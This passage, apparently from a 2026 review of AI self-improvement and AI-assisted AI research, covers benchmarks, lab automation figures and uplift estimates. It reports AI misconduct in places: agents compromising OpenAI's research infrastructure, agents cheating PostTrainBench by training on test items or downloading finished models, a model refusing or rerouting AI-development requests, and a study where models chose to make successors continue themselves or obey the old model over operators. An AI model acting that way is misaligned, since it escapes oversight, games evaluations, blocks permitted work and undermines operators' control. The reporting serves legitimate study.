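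| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the agent for the task | 0.10 |
| Only the improver | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The first and third rows compare two improvers with the same starting point and budget, a comparison that Chen and colleagues found in few papers. The later improver did far better. It had added a record of past scores and a memory for its conclusions, which included a note that version 55 had been the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. Improvers from the earlier system, by contrast, gained nothing on the new task.

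This is some of the clearest evidence that a system can get better at making improvements, but the size of the gain is misleading. The starting grader scored 0 because it also gave answers in the wrong format, and the original improver usually failed to fix this. A large part of the 0.62 may come from correcting the format.

In a longer experiment, the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds. Systems with evolved improvers reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised the level the system could eventually reach.

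Other groups have changed different parts of the design. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. Jeff Clune, a co-author of both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagent papers, has co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that raised more than $650 million within a few months. Schlak reports that in July 2026 Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

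### Whether the gains carry over

An agent can get better at the tasks it practised without becoming more capable in general. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with six text-based games, including a farming game and a version of Minesweeper. It compared three methods that do not change the model's weights: ACE, which keeps a growing book of advice; AHE, which also revises the agent's tools and code; and the hyperagent.

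Each method improved an agent on one game at a time, and the researchers then tested the agent on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. Three methods and six games gave 18 cases. The last test used only hyperagents and four of the games.

| Test | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|
| Tasks the agent had already practised | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks from the same game | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks from the same game | 14 of 18 |
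| A different game that needs the same main skill | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different main skill | 5 of 8 |

The table counts every rise, however small, and some of the scores come from only five tasks. The gains within a game look fairly reliable and aren't just memorised answers, but they help with another game only about half the time. All three methods improved at the Minesweeper game after practising on Hero, another reasoning game, but practising on Minesweeper made all three worse at Hero. Scores fell even on 8 of the 18 sets of practised tasks, which suggests that later changes sometimes undid earlier ones.

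Practising on varied tasks can greatly improve a hyperagent's performance on new ones. In Combat, a fighting game, a hyperagent that practised on varied tasks scored 1.43 on new tasks, while one that repeated a single task scored 0.77. In Hero, however, the hyperagent that repeated a single task did slightly better on new tasks of the same difficulty.

The researchers also examined the 915 changes that the agents had kept at the end. About 88% changed prompts and memory, and 12% changed the surrounding code. None changed the improver, although the hyperagents were free to rewrite it. So the final agents often played these games better, but they had no better method of improving.

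In a follow-up experiment on Combat, Xu and colleagues applied the hyperagent method to an existing scaffold and explicitly allowed changes to the improver. This time, 20% to 45% of the changes the agents kept were to the improver. One version raised the score from 0.75 to 1.33, while the same system with a fixed improver reached 1.21. About four-fifths of the gain therefore didn't require a better improver, a larger share than in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run.

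## How much of AI development is now done by models

Most of the self-improving systems described so far are research projects. At the companies that build the leading models, more of the help comes from coding agents that staff use throughout the day and from models that write or grade training material for other models. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this in 2026, but they chose what to measure and release, and some of Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its share sale. Outside evidence is scarce. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, called an independent October report "a rare look" at how AI companies are working on self-improvement.

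### Six phases of the work

OpenAI categorizes its agents' work using a classification from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The classification divides AI research and development into six phases. The examples below again use the company that wants its model to get better at long debugging jobs.

| Phase | Example |
|---|---|
| Decide | Spend this month's computing power on debugging or on translation |
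| Design | Plan to add records of debugging sessions and try them on small networks |
| Build | Write the code and collect the records |
| Run | Launch the training runs and watch for crashes |
| Analyse | Work out whether a lower error on the records means better debugging |
| Communicate | Report the result to the team that trains the next model |

OpenAI sorted the tokens from its researchers' coding agents by type of work. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

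This count measures how much the agents write, which is a poor guide to how much their writing matters. A 500-line program takes thousands of tokens, whereas "drop the larger step size" takes a handful and may save a week of computing. Planning would therefore make up a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it. We need other evidence to find out who makes the decisions.

### Deciding and designing

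People still make the large decisions. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities, choose which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. On 20 July 2026, they shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August, they restricted work on the Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. An increase for other models offset about 85% of that drop, apparently because researchers found other uses for the chips.

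Agents do more of the design work, at least when someone gives them a goal. Anthropic reports that its staff can give Claude a vaguely specified engineering problem without saying how to solve it. In research, Claude-powered agents have proposed and tested their own hypotheses on a safety problem, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Inventing a new training method seems much harder. In an early test by Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026), agents achieved at most 15% of the gain from a method people had recently invented.

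The small decisions researchers make every day, such as what to try next when a training run keeps crashing, fall between these levels. Anthropic looked for moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview was judged better 64% of the time in April 2026.

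Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers' decisions had gone badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. A model that beat them only when they made a mistake could still be worse the rest of the time. With only 129 cases, each score also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The improvement is probably real, but this is modest evidence of research judgement.

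### Building

Claude now writes nearly all of Anthropic's code. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. By May 2026 the share was over 80%. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that it was over 90% in September, citing the company's prospectus. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code and that engineers then reviewed it.

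The share measures how much of the code's text Claude produced. An engineer may still have thought of the change, rejected two attempts and approved the third. As the share nears 100%, small increases can also reflect large changes in output. At 80%, Claude writes four lines for every line a person writes, and at 90% it writes nine. If people kept writing the same amount, Claude's output would have more than doubled.

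Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day, a number that was flat from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Infobae, citing the company's October filing, reported that the third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level. A more than fivefold rise in one quarter is surprisingly large, and the two figures may not count code in the same way.

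Anthropic warns that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If a model writes 300 lines where 100 would do, the count triples and the program becomes harder to maintain. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so it didn't save four years of work.

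Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agree.

OpenAI's agents have more trouble with some kinds of code. From 1 August to 18 October 2026, they succeeded without human help on an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents may have finished some of the other 75% with human help, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) goes too far in describing them all as failures.

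### Running

Over the same period, the agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems. This is probably easier because the agent doesn't have to build anything, and many faults leave obvious signs, such as a sudden jump in error or a machine that stops responding. Unlike a person, an agent can also watch a three-week run without stopping to sleep.

Agents also fix problems in the systems used to train models. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers but little other information. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

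OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. How much of that increase came from agents is unclear, because OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period.

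### Analysing and communicating

Claude can often find out why something went wrong. In May 2026 it succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended sessions at Anthropic, such as the investigation of the crashing jobs, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge rated a session a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session could therefore count as a success even if the user accepted a wrong explanation. For example, a model might attribute a lower error to new data when it really came from a lucky run, and nobody may correct it until the next experiment fails. Anthropic says that its staff are still better at deciding which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

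There is less evidence about communication. Agents write more of it than they used to, but the clearest change is that people ask one another fewer questions. At OpenAI, posts have declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical help, and the questions don't seem to have moved to another channel run by people. One Anthropic employee said that Claude is faster than a colleague and that asking it doesn't mean owing a favour, but that each request is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

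### Agent-hours and spending

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday across all six phases. The company counts every eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday, so the ratio equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

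Agent-workdays measure running time, so they should not be read as three extra colleagues for every researcher. If four agents each spend two hours on a different fix for the same bug and the researcher uses one of the fixes, that counts as a full agent-workday, even though three-quarters of the work was discarded. Running time can also understate an agent's contribution, since an agent may need ten minutes for something that takes a person a day. In its November report, OpenAI classes agent use as an input to research, along with how researchers allocate their time, and lists experiments and code changes separately as outputs.

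OpenAI also values agent use at the prices that outside customers would pay.

| Value of agent use per researcher per day | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |

The median quadrupled in about two months. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a similar pace for OpenAI's researchers. Most recently, the median grew somewhat more slowly, by 62% from September to October, which would double it about every six weeks. Measured in tokens, the research department's median use was already 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*.

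These sums don't measure what OpenAI spends on the agents, because it runs its own models. They can also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, or when a new scaffold makes agents write more for the same task. Use is uneven, with the 90th-percentile researcher using nearly ten times as much as the median. Fortune reported in September that a few people seemed comfortable working with many agents, while most used them more hesitantly.

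Anthropic has made a similar comparison with wages. Linford reports that the company's internal Claude use, again valued at list prices, passed its payroll in April 2026. The comparison shows how heavily Anthropic relies on Claude, but a dollar's worth of tokens may not produce as much as a dollar of salary.

OpenAI has also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. That is a strong preference, especially since researchers usually want more computing power than they can get. But the question was hypothetical, and a team that has reorganised its work around agents would find it painful to lose them even if they had brought only a moderate gain.

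### Task success

A more direct measure is how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. OpenAI groups tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, then calculates the share that agents complete without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real research tasks, which makes the figures more relevant to AI development than most benchmark scores. But researchers decide what to delegate, and they may choose differently as they learn what agents are good at, which can raise the success rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the overall success rate is 52%. If they later make 70% of their requests about monitoring,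 it rises to 63%. OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks, which would instead hide some of the agents' progress.

OpenAI's earlier report, from September, shows how such a measurement works. A model examined records of researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The company left out sessions with an unclear outcome, which may include those where an agent's work looked plausible but nobody tested it. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable.

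The September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a rescue or a short message telling the agent which dataset to use. Even a short message can be crucial, because an agent working on the wrong dataset could produce a day of useless results.

### What it means for Claude to lead

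Anthropic's broadest estimate is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic uses "led" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise it.

This can be true while Claude writes over 90% of the code. An engineer might ask Claude for a function, check it, then ask for a test and then a graph. Claude writes all the code, but the engineer leads the task. Another engineer might tell Claude that networks trained on debugging records have got worse at arithmetic, and ask it to find out why and fix the problem. If Claude returns a few hours later with a working fix, Claude led the task. Both sessions raise the share of code that Claude wrote, but only the second raises the share of work that it led.

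In the second session, the engineer still noticed the problem and decided it was worth solving. Claude could therefore lead every task at Anthropic while people still chose all the tasks.

The percentage of work that a model leads also depends on how people divide and weight the work. If a team has nine one-hour fixes and one 36-hour project, and Claude leads only the fixes, then Claude leads 90% of the work when counted by task but 20% when counted by hours.

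Anthropic's own models did the rating. If the rating model has the same blind spots as the model that did the work, it may give that model credit for tasks that needed more human guidance, or miss flaws in the results. The trend is still informative if the rating errors are the same every month, and a rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be explained by small errors. The exact level is less certain, and having people rate a random sample of the tasks would help to check it.

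### Models that write training data

Even if a company's employees wrote all its code by hand, they could still train its next model largely on text and grades produced by the last one. Neither Anthropic's share of code written by models nor OpenAI's count of agent-hours is designed to measure this contribution. Owen and Bye list creating datasets among the kinds of AI research that models can already do, citing DeepSeek's work on its R1 model.

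DeepSeek's report on a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), describes how an agent produced practice tasks for training other agents:

1. The agent started with a category, such as planning a trip, and filled a small database with information that it found or made up.
2. It wrote tools for searching the database.
3. It wrote a task, a solution and a program that checks solutions. The solution had to use the tools and could not read the database directly.
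4. It made the task harder in stages, adding tools when the existing ones were no longer enough.

DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts, since a task with no successes gives reinforcement learning almost no signal. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. Here a model did much of the "build" phase for the data as well as the code. People chose the overall procedure and the rule for keeping tasks, and the checking programs verified each attempt. The quality of those checks depends on the agent that wrote them. If a program for trip planning doesn't check the budget, the trained model may learn to ignore budgets.

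### Models that grade answers

Programs can't check many of the answers that models give. For these, companies used to rely on people to compare pairs of answers, then trained a second model to predict their preferences. In 2022 Anthropic had a model make some of these comparisons instead, in a method called Constitutional AI.

The method begins with a model answering a harmful request. The model then criticises its own answer according to a written principle, such as avoiding help with crimes, and revises it. Ordinary training on the revised answers produces a better starting model. This model next writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a grader model estimates which answer fits a principle better. A preference model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score r, so that

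P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A has a score of 1.2 and answer B has 0.2, the preference model gives A a 73% chance of being better. If the grader's probability for A is 80%, training widens the gap between the scores. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the original experiment, AI feedback was used to judge harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness.

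Anthropic has since extended the approach. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for Claude and said that Claude uses the document to write several kinds of training data and to rank possible responses. An existing model therefore helps shape its successors' values as well as their skills. DeepSeek also trained V3.2 partly with a grader model, which followed a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

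AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback, and a grader model can apply a long set of principles to millions of answers. But it is a weaker check than a proof checker or a test suite. If the grader scores confident answers above accurate ones, reinforcement learning will push the new model towards confidence over accuracy, and that model may later serve as the grader for another.

### Models as teachers

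In distillation, a model called the student learns to imitate another called the teacher. Suppose the teacher reads the start of a sentence and gives the next word a 70% chance of being "bus", 20% of being "car" and 10% of being "tram". Ordinary text would show the student only the one word that came next. The teacher's percentages also show it which other words were reasonable. The student's error at this point in the text is

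−Σ p(w) ln q(w),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w and q(w) is the student's. If the student's probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, its error is 0.90. Gradient descent reduces this towards 0.80, the minimum, which the student reaches when its percentages match the teacher's.

Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models says that the company trained the smaller ones by distillation, in which a model learns to match a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for the next token. To save storage, Google kept the teacher's probabilities for only some of the possible tokens. Distillation gives customers cheaper models that are nearly as good for many purposes, but it doesn't by itself improve the best model, unlike the savings that AlphaEvolve found in Gemini's training.

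A teacher can also write worked solutions for the student to copy. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, most of which were reasoning written by DeepSeek's own models. The student solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek instead trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. The small model apparently learned more from a strong teacher's successful attempts than from its own.

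Distillation can also contribute to a company's best model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, all from the same pretrained model. The specialists then generated training data for a single general model. That model scored slightly below each specialist in that specialist's area, and further reinforcement learning closed most of the gap. The general model could become more capable overall than any specialist because it learned from the answers of all of them, and each had been trained on different problems.

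## How well models do AI research in controlled tests

Companies' own records are hard to interpret, partly because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. In a controlled test, every system gets the same problem, starting point and time limit, which makes results easier to compare. But most tests need a problem that a program can score, so they cover some research skills much better than others.

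### Speeding up a training program

Execution is the easiest skill to test. In Anthropic's recurring test of speeding up a small training program, described earlier, Claude's average speedup had reached about 52-fold by April 2026, compared with 4-fold for a skilled person. Data Science Dojo reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, reached 69.61-fold.

Real training runs would not speed up nearly as much, because companies have already tuned the code for their largest runs. Suppose the original program takes 520 seconds, an engineer gets it down to 130, and Claude gets it down to 10. Claude's speed-up is 52-fold, but it would be only 13-fold if the test had started from the engineer's version. A rewrite also can't push a chip past its maximum speed, so if a run already reaches 80% of that speed, the best possible speed-up is 1.25-fold.

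The time limit can also determine whether agents or people score higher. In November 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that 61 human experts also attempted. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the agents. The experts gained more from extra time, but the agents ran on models from 2024, so this may not hold for newer ones.

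These tests are now largely too easy for newer models. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's evaluations, reports that the model saturated all of Anthropic's automated AI-research tasks. In one, it achieved a 399-fold speed-up of a kernel, a small program that runs directly on a chip. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the model also completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

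### Training a better model

Making a model more capable is harder than making its training code faster. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small pretrained model, one H100 chip and ten hours. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, the agent chooses the data and the training method, without starter code or human help. The final score is an average over four models and seven benchmarks.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), the paper that introduced the test in March, reports 23.2% for the best agent and 51.1% for the official versions of the models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions. The developers weren't limited to one chip and ten hours, as the agents were, so the gap doesn't show how a person would do under the same limits. Agents can beat the official version on a narrow target, as GPT-5.1 Codex Max did when it trained one model to score 89% on a test of calling software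 functions. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that raised the March scores by adding structure to the agent's work. One of these, AutoTrainess, sets out separate steps for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. *TrainExplorer* (2026) notes that AutoTrainess's interfaces include human expertise about training, so the agent isn't responsible for all of the gain. RSI-Dojo instead generates many practice tasks in post-training and uses records of agents' attempts to train the underlying model. Gradient descent could then build the skill of running post-training into the model's weights.

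### Choosing the training data

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on one part of AI research, improving a model's training data. Each agent tried to raise the same 35-billion-weight model's scores on six benchmarks while changing little else. The agent studied the model's failures, built a dataset, received a copy of the model trained on that dataset along with its scores, and decided what to change next. Each run had a budget of about 16 hours and $500 for training.

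| Benchmark | Before training | Lowest-scoring agent | Highest-scoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 12% | 33% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 5% | 22% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| AIME 2026 (contest mathematics) | 30% | 33% | 53% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1% | 6% | 20% |

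In 20 of the 24 cases, the agent's chosen model beat the original. Some of that improvement may have come from Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that the agents could use to write worked solutions for the training data. The study has no human baseline.

It is less clear that the agents learned from feedback. In 14 of the 24 runs (58%), a later attempt beat the first, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign of research ability. But a typical run had only four or five attempts. If four equally good attempts differed only by luck, at least one of the later three would beat the first 75% of the time. In 23 of the 24 runs, the agent continued after reaching its best score, and 18 of those runs ended on a lower one. A few runs do seem to include real discoveries. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 scored below 15% on AIME for eight attempts, then reached 55%.

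Meng and colleagues also tried a more direct form of self-improvement, in which Kimi K2.6 acted as the researcher and trained copies of itself. The original model solved 33% of a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the first trained copy that the agent tested solved 8%. The agent's conversion program had dropped the results of tool calls from that copy's training records. Another copy, trained more gently on repaired records, solved 21%.

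As a check, the agent then trained a copy on a single 39-token example with a tiny step size. This should have changed almost nothing, but the copy scored 22%. So some of the drop in score probably came from chance or from how the system ran the trained copies, rather than from bad data. None of the six scored copies matched the original.

### Changing the learning algorithm

A better learning algorithm could help every later training run. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find one, using ten research projects, each with working code. An agent had four hours on one chip to rewrite the code and test ideas on a quick, rough measure. The researchers then ran the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with a program the agent could not access.

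A result that improves on the original gets the score

0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (x* − b),

where x is the new result, b is what the original algorithm achieves and x* is a perfect result. In one project, an agent raised a model's accuracy at following instructions from 42.4% to 62.2%, which gives a score of 0.41. Matching the original gives 0.1.

Six systems, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made things worse or produced no usable model. The averages look lower than they should because a small model may be unable to reach a perfect result with any algorithm. In one coding project, the original algorithm scored 12.7% and the best of 29 configurations reached only 13.8%. The study also doesn't show what a researcher could do in the same four hours.

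In 141 of the 263 submissions that the researchers could classify, the agent changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length, its step size or which saved version to keep. In the other 122, it changed how the model learns, for example by altering the error measure or the training data. Those 122 had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Agents made such changes in 8% of submissions at the lowest reasoning effort and 64% at the highest. Stronger systems made them more often, so the difference in scores partly reflects which systems tried them.

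Some of the highest scores came from avoiding the original problem. One project used reinforcement learning to teach a model a board puzzle. Several agents instead generated many boards, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to copy those moves, after which it solved every test puzzle. This method would not help with a task where nobody can calculate the best move, so a successor model might gain little from it.

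Chi and colleagues also cite a comparison based on Karpathy's autoresearch, the loop in which an agent edits one training file. The agent's edits behaved much like a search over training settings, and two conventional search methods did better than the agent.

The newest comparable test, SelfImprove-Bench, let agents revise their scaffolds while the model's weights stayed fixed. As described earlier, the gains did not reliably carry over. In one case reported by Xu and colleagues, an agent's score on the harder tasks in a game fell from 1.0 before practice to 0.6 afterwards.

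Public benchmarks may also miss what the strongest models can do. Data Science Dojo reports that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, passed requests about developing frontier language models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or sent them to the weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

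### An open-ended safety project

The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 project had more freedom. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Several agents worked in parallel and shared their findings.

Anthropic measured how much of a performance gap each method recovered:

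share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the weak model's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. With the example numbers, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working a normal week would put in about 80 hours, so the researchers might have narrowed the difference with more time.

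The agents designed every experiment, which goes well beyond making a given program faster. But people had written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a score to improve. Anthropic also says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One possible reason is that a long search can find methods that suit the particular models and data used for scoring. A good researcher would want to know early whether a method works more widely, and may accept a lower score to find out.

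### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's comparison of next steps, described in the previous section, is the most direct of these tests of research judgement. It covers 129 moments in the company's research sessions when a person had taken a detour. A Claude judge preferred the model's suggested next step to the person's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

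Anthropic chose moments in which the researcher's next move was weak, which makes the models look good because a weak move is easier to improve on. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The overall result depends heavily on how often the researcher has chosen badly. Suppose a model wins at these two rates, 64% when the researcher has chosen badly and 20% when the researcher has chosen well. If the two cases are equally common, it wins 42% of the time overall. It would win more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in more than about 68% of cases.

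Another problem is that the judge could see how the person's choice had turned out, but not how the model's suggestion would have, because nobody had tried it. The judge can therefore prefer a model's suggestion that sounds plausible but would have failed to a person's choice that is known to have failed. Trying both would be a better test, but much more expensive. The comparison between models is more reliable because every model was tested on the same moments.

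### Deciding what a successor should be like

A model that designs its own successor needs more than research skill, because it has to build the successor its developers want. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, examined how a model's idea of itself might affect this. They trained several versions of each of five open models, and each version learned a different answer to what "I" refers to: its weights, a running process, a whole family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each answer expressed no wishes or values.

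In one scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor and will soon be retired, with a backup kept. It can make the successor a continuation of itself, make it prioritize the old model's instructions over the operator's, or make it follow the operator.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Continuation of itself | Follows the old model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
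| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

A successor has new weights and runs as a new process, but it can share a family, a goal or preferences with the old model. The models trained to identify with something a successor could share were much more likely to choose continuation.

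In a second scenario, the model prepared the successor's training data, which included examples of six ideas of the self. It could keep the six ideas in equal shares or increase one to half of the examples. Depending on the version, the trained models promoted their own idea in 67% to 88% of responses.

These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations. The models had no tools and no real successor to configure, and the first scenario openly listed continuation as an option. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, although the pattern was fairly consistent across the five models. The models without the added training almost always chose to follow the operator. The study is good evidence that a small amount of training about identity can change such answers, but weak evidence about what a capable agent would do during a real training run.

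### Research skills shown and not shown

Models can improve a program's score on a fixed test, often by more than a skilled person manages in a day. They can also design and run a long series of experiments when people supply the question and the scoring method, though the best evidence for this comes from a single project. Agents sometimes find better training data or a better learning algorithm, but not yet reliably. Most of the benchmarks lack a comparison with people given the same budget.

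The evidence that models have good research judgement is much weaker. In the next-step test, models often improved on a researcher's poor decision but rarely beat a good one. None of these tests required a model to choose a research problem and then measured whether the choice was worthwhile.

The skills missing from the tests appear to matter a great deal in practice. Although Mythos Preview had saturated Anthropic's automated research tasks, only one of 18 people in an internal survey thought it could replace entry-level staff. In September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, that the model was still "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

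## Whether AI help has sped up AI progress, and whether the gain would compound

Models can pass research tests and write most of a company's code without making the company's next model arrive any sooner. They may save time on work that mattered little, or researchers may still have to wait for experiments that take as long as before. Asking researchers whether AI has sped up their work is unreliable, because people are poor judges of how much time it saves them.

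### Feeling faster

Developers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up, as METR found in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but tasks had taken them about 20% longer with AI.

Part of the error may arise because AI-written code can look finished before it is, and a quick first draft is easier to remember than the small repairs that follow. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a separate test in which agents' code often passed automatic checks but rarely passed a manual review.

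The trial is a poor guide to current tools. In newer data from METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Neither figure differs clearly from zero. Both are probably too low, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. According to Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, that preference is now strong enough to rule out a proper randomised trial. METR has instead surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who estimated that AI made them about twice as fast on average.

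Anthropic surveyed its staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff instead did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The article calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

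Anthropic's staff may have meant something weaker, since a researcher who makes four graphs instead of one has four times the output even if she learns little from the extra three. If they overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, their true gain would still be large, at about 2.8 times, but we have no good reason to assume the errors were the same size.

### From lines of code to research

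In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate the gain without relying on anyone's impressions. He started from Anthropic's count of merged code per person, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI gave them no help with anything else.

His simplest model is the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard tool in economics:

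research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. With β = 0.5, doubling both kinds of work doubles research output, while doubling only the code raises it by 41%. An eightfold increase in code is three doublings, so output rises by 1.41³, or 2.83 times. The general formula is

U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and U is researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher gets done.

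This is above the twofold limit that Amdahl's law sets when half the work speeds up, because the law assumes that research needs code and other work in a fixed ratio. Under that assumption, the amount of code could at most double too. Anthropic's code rose eightfold, so its researchers must be using more code for each hour of other work, perhaps by running checks that they used to skip.

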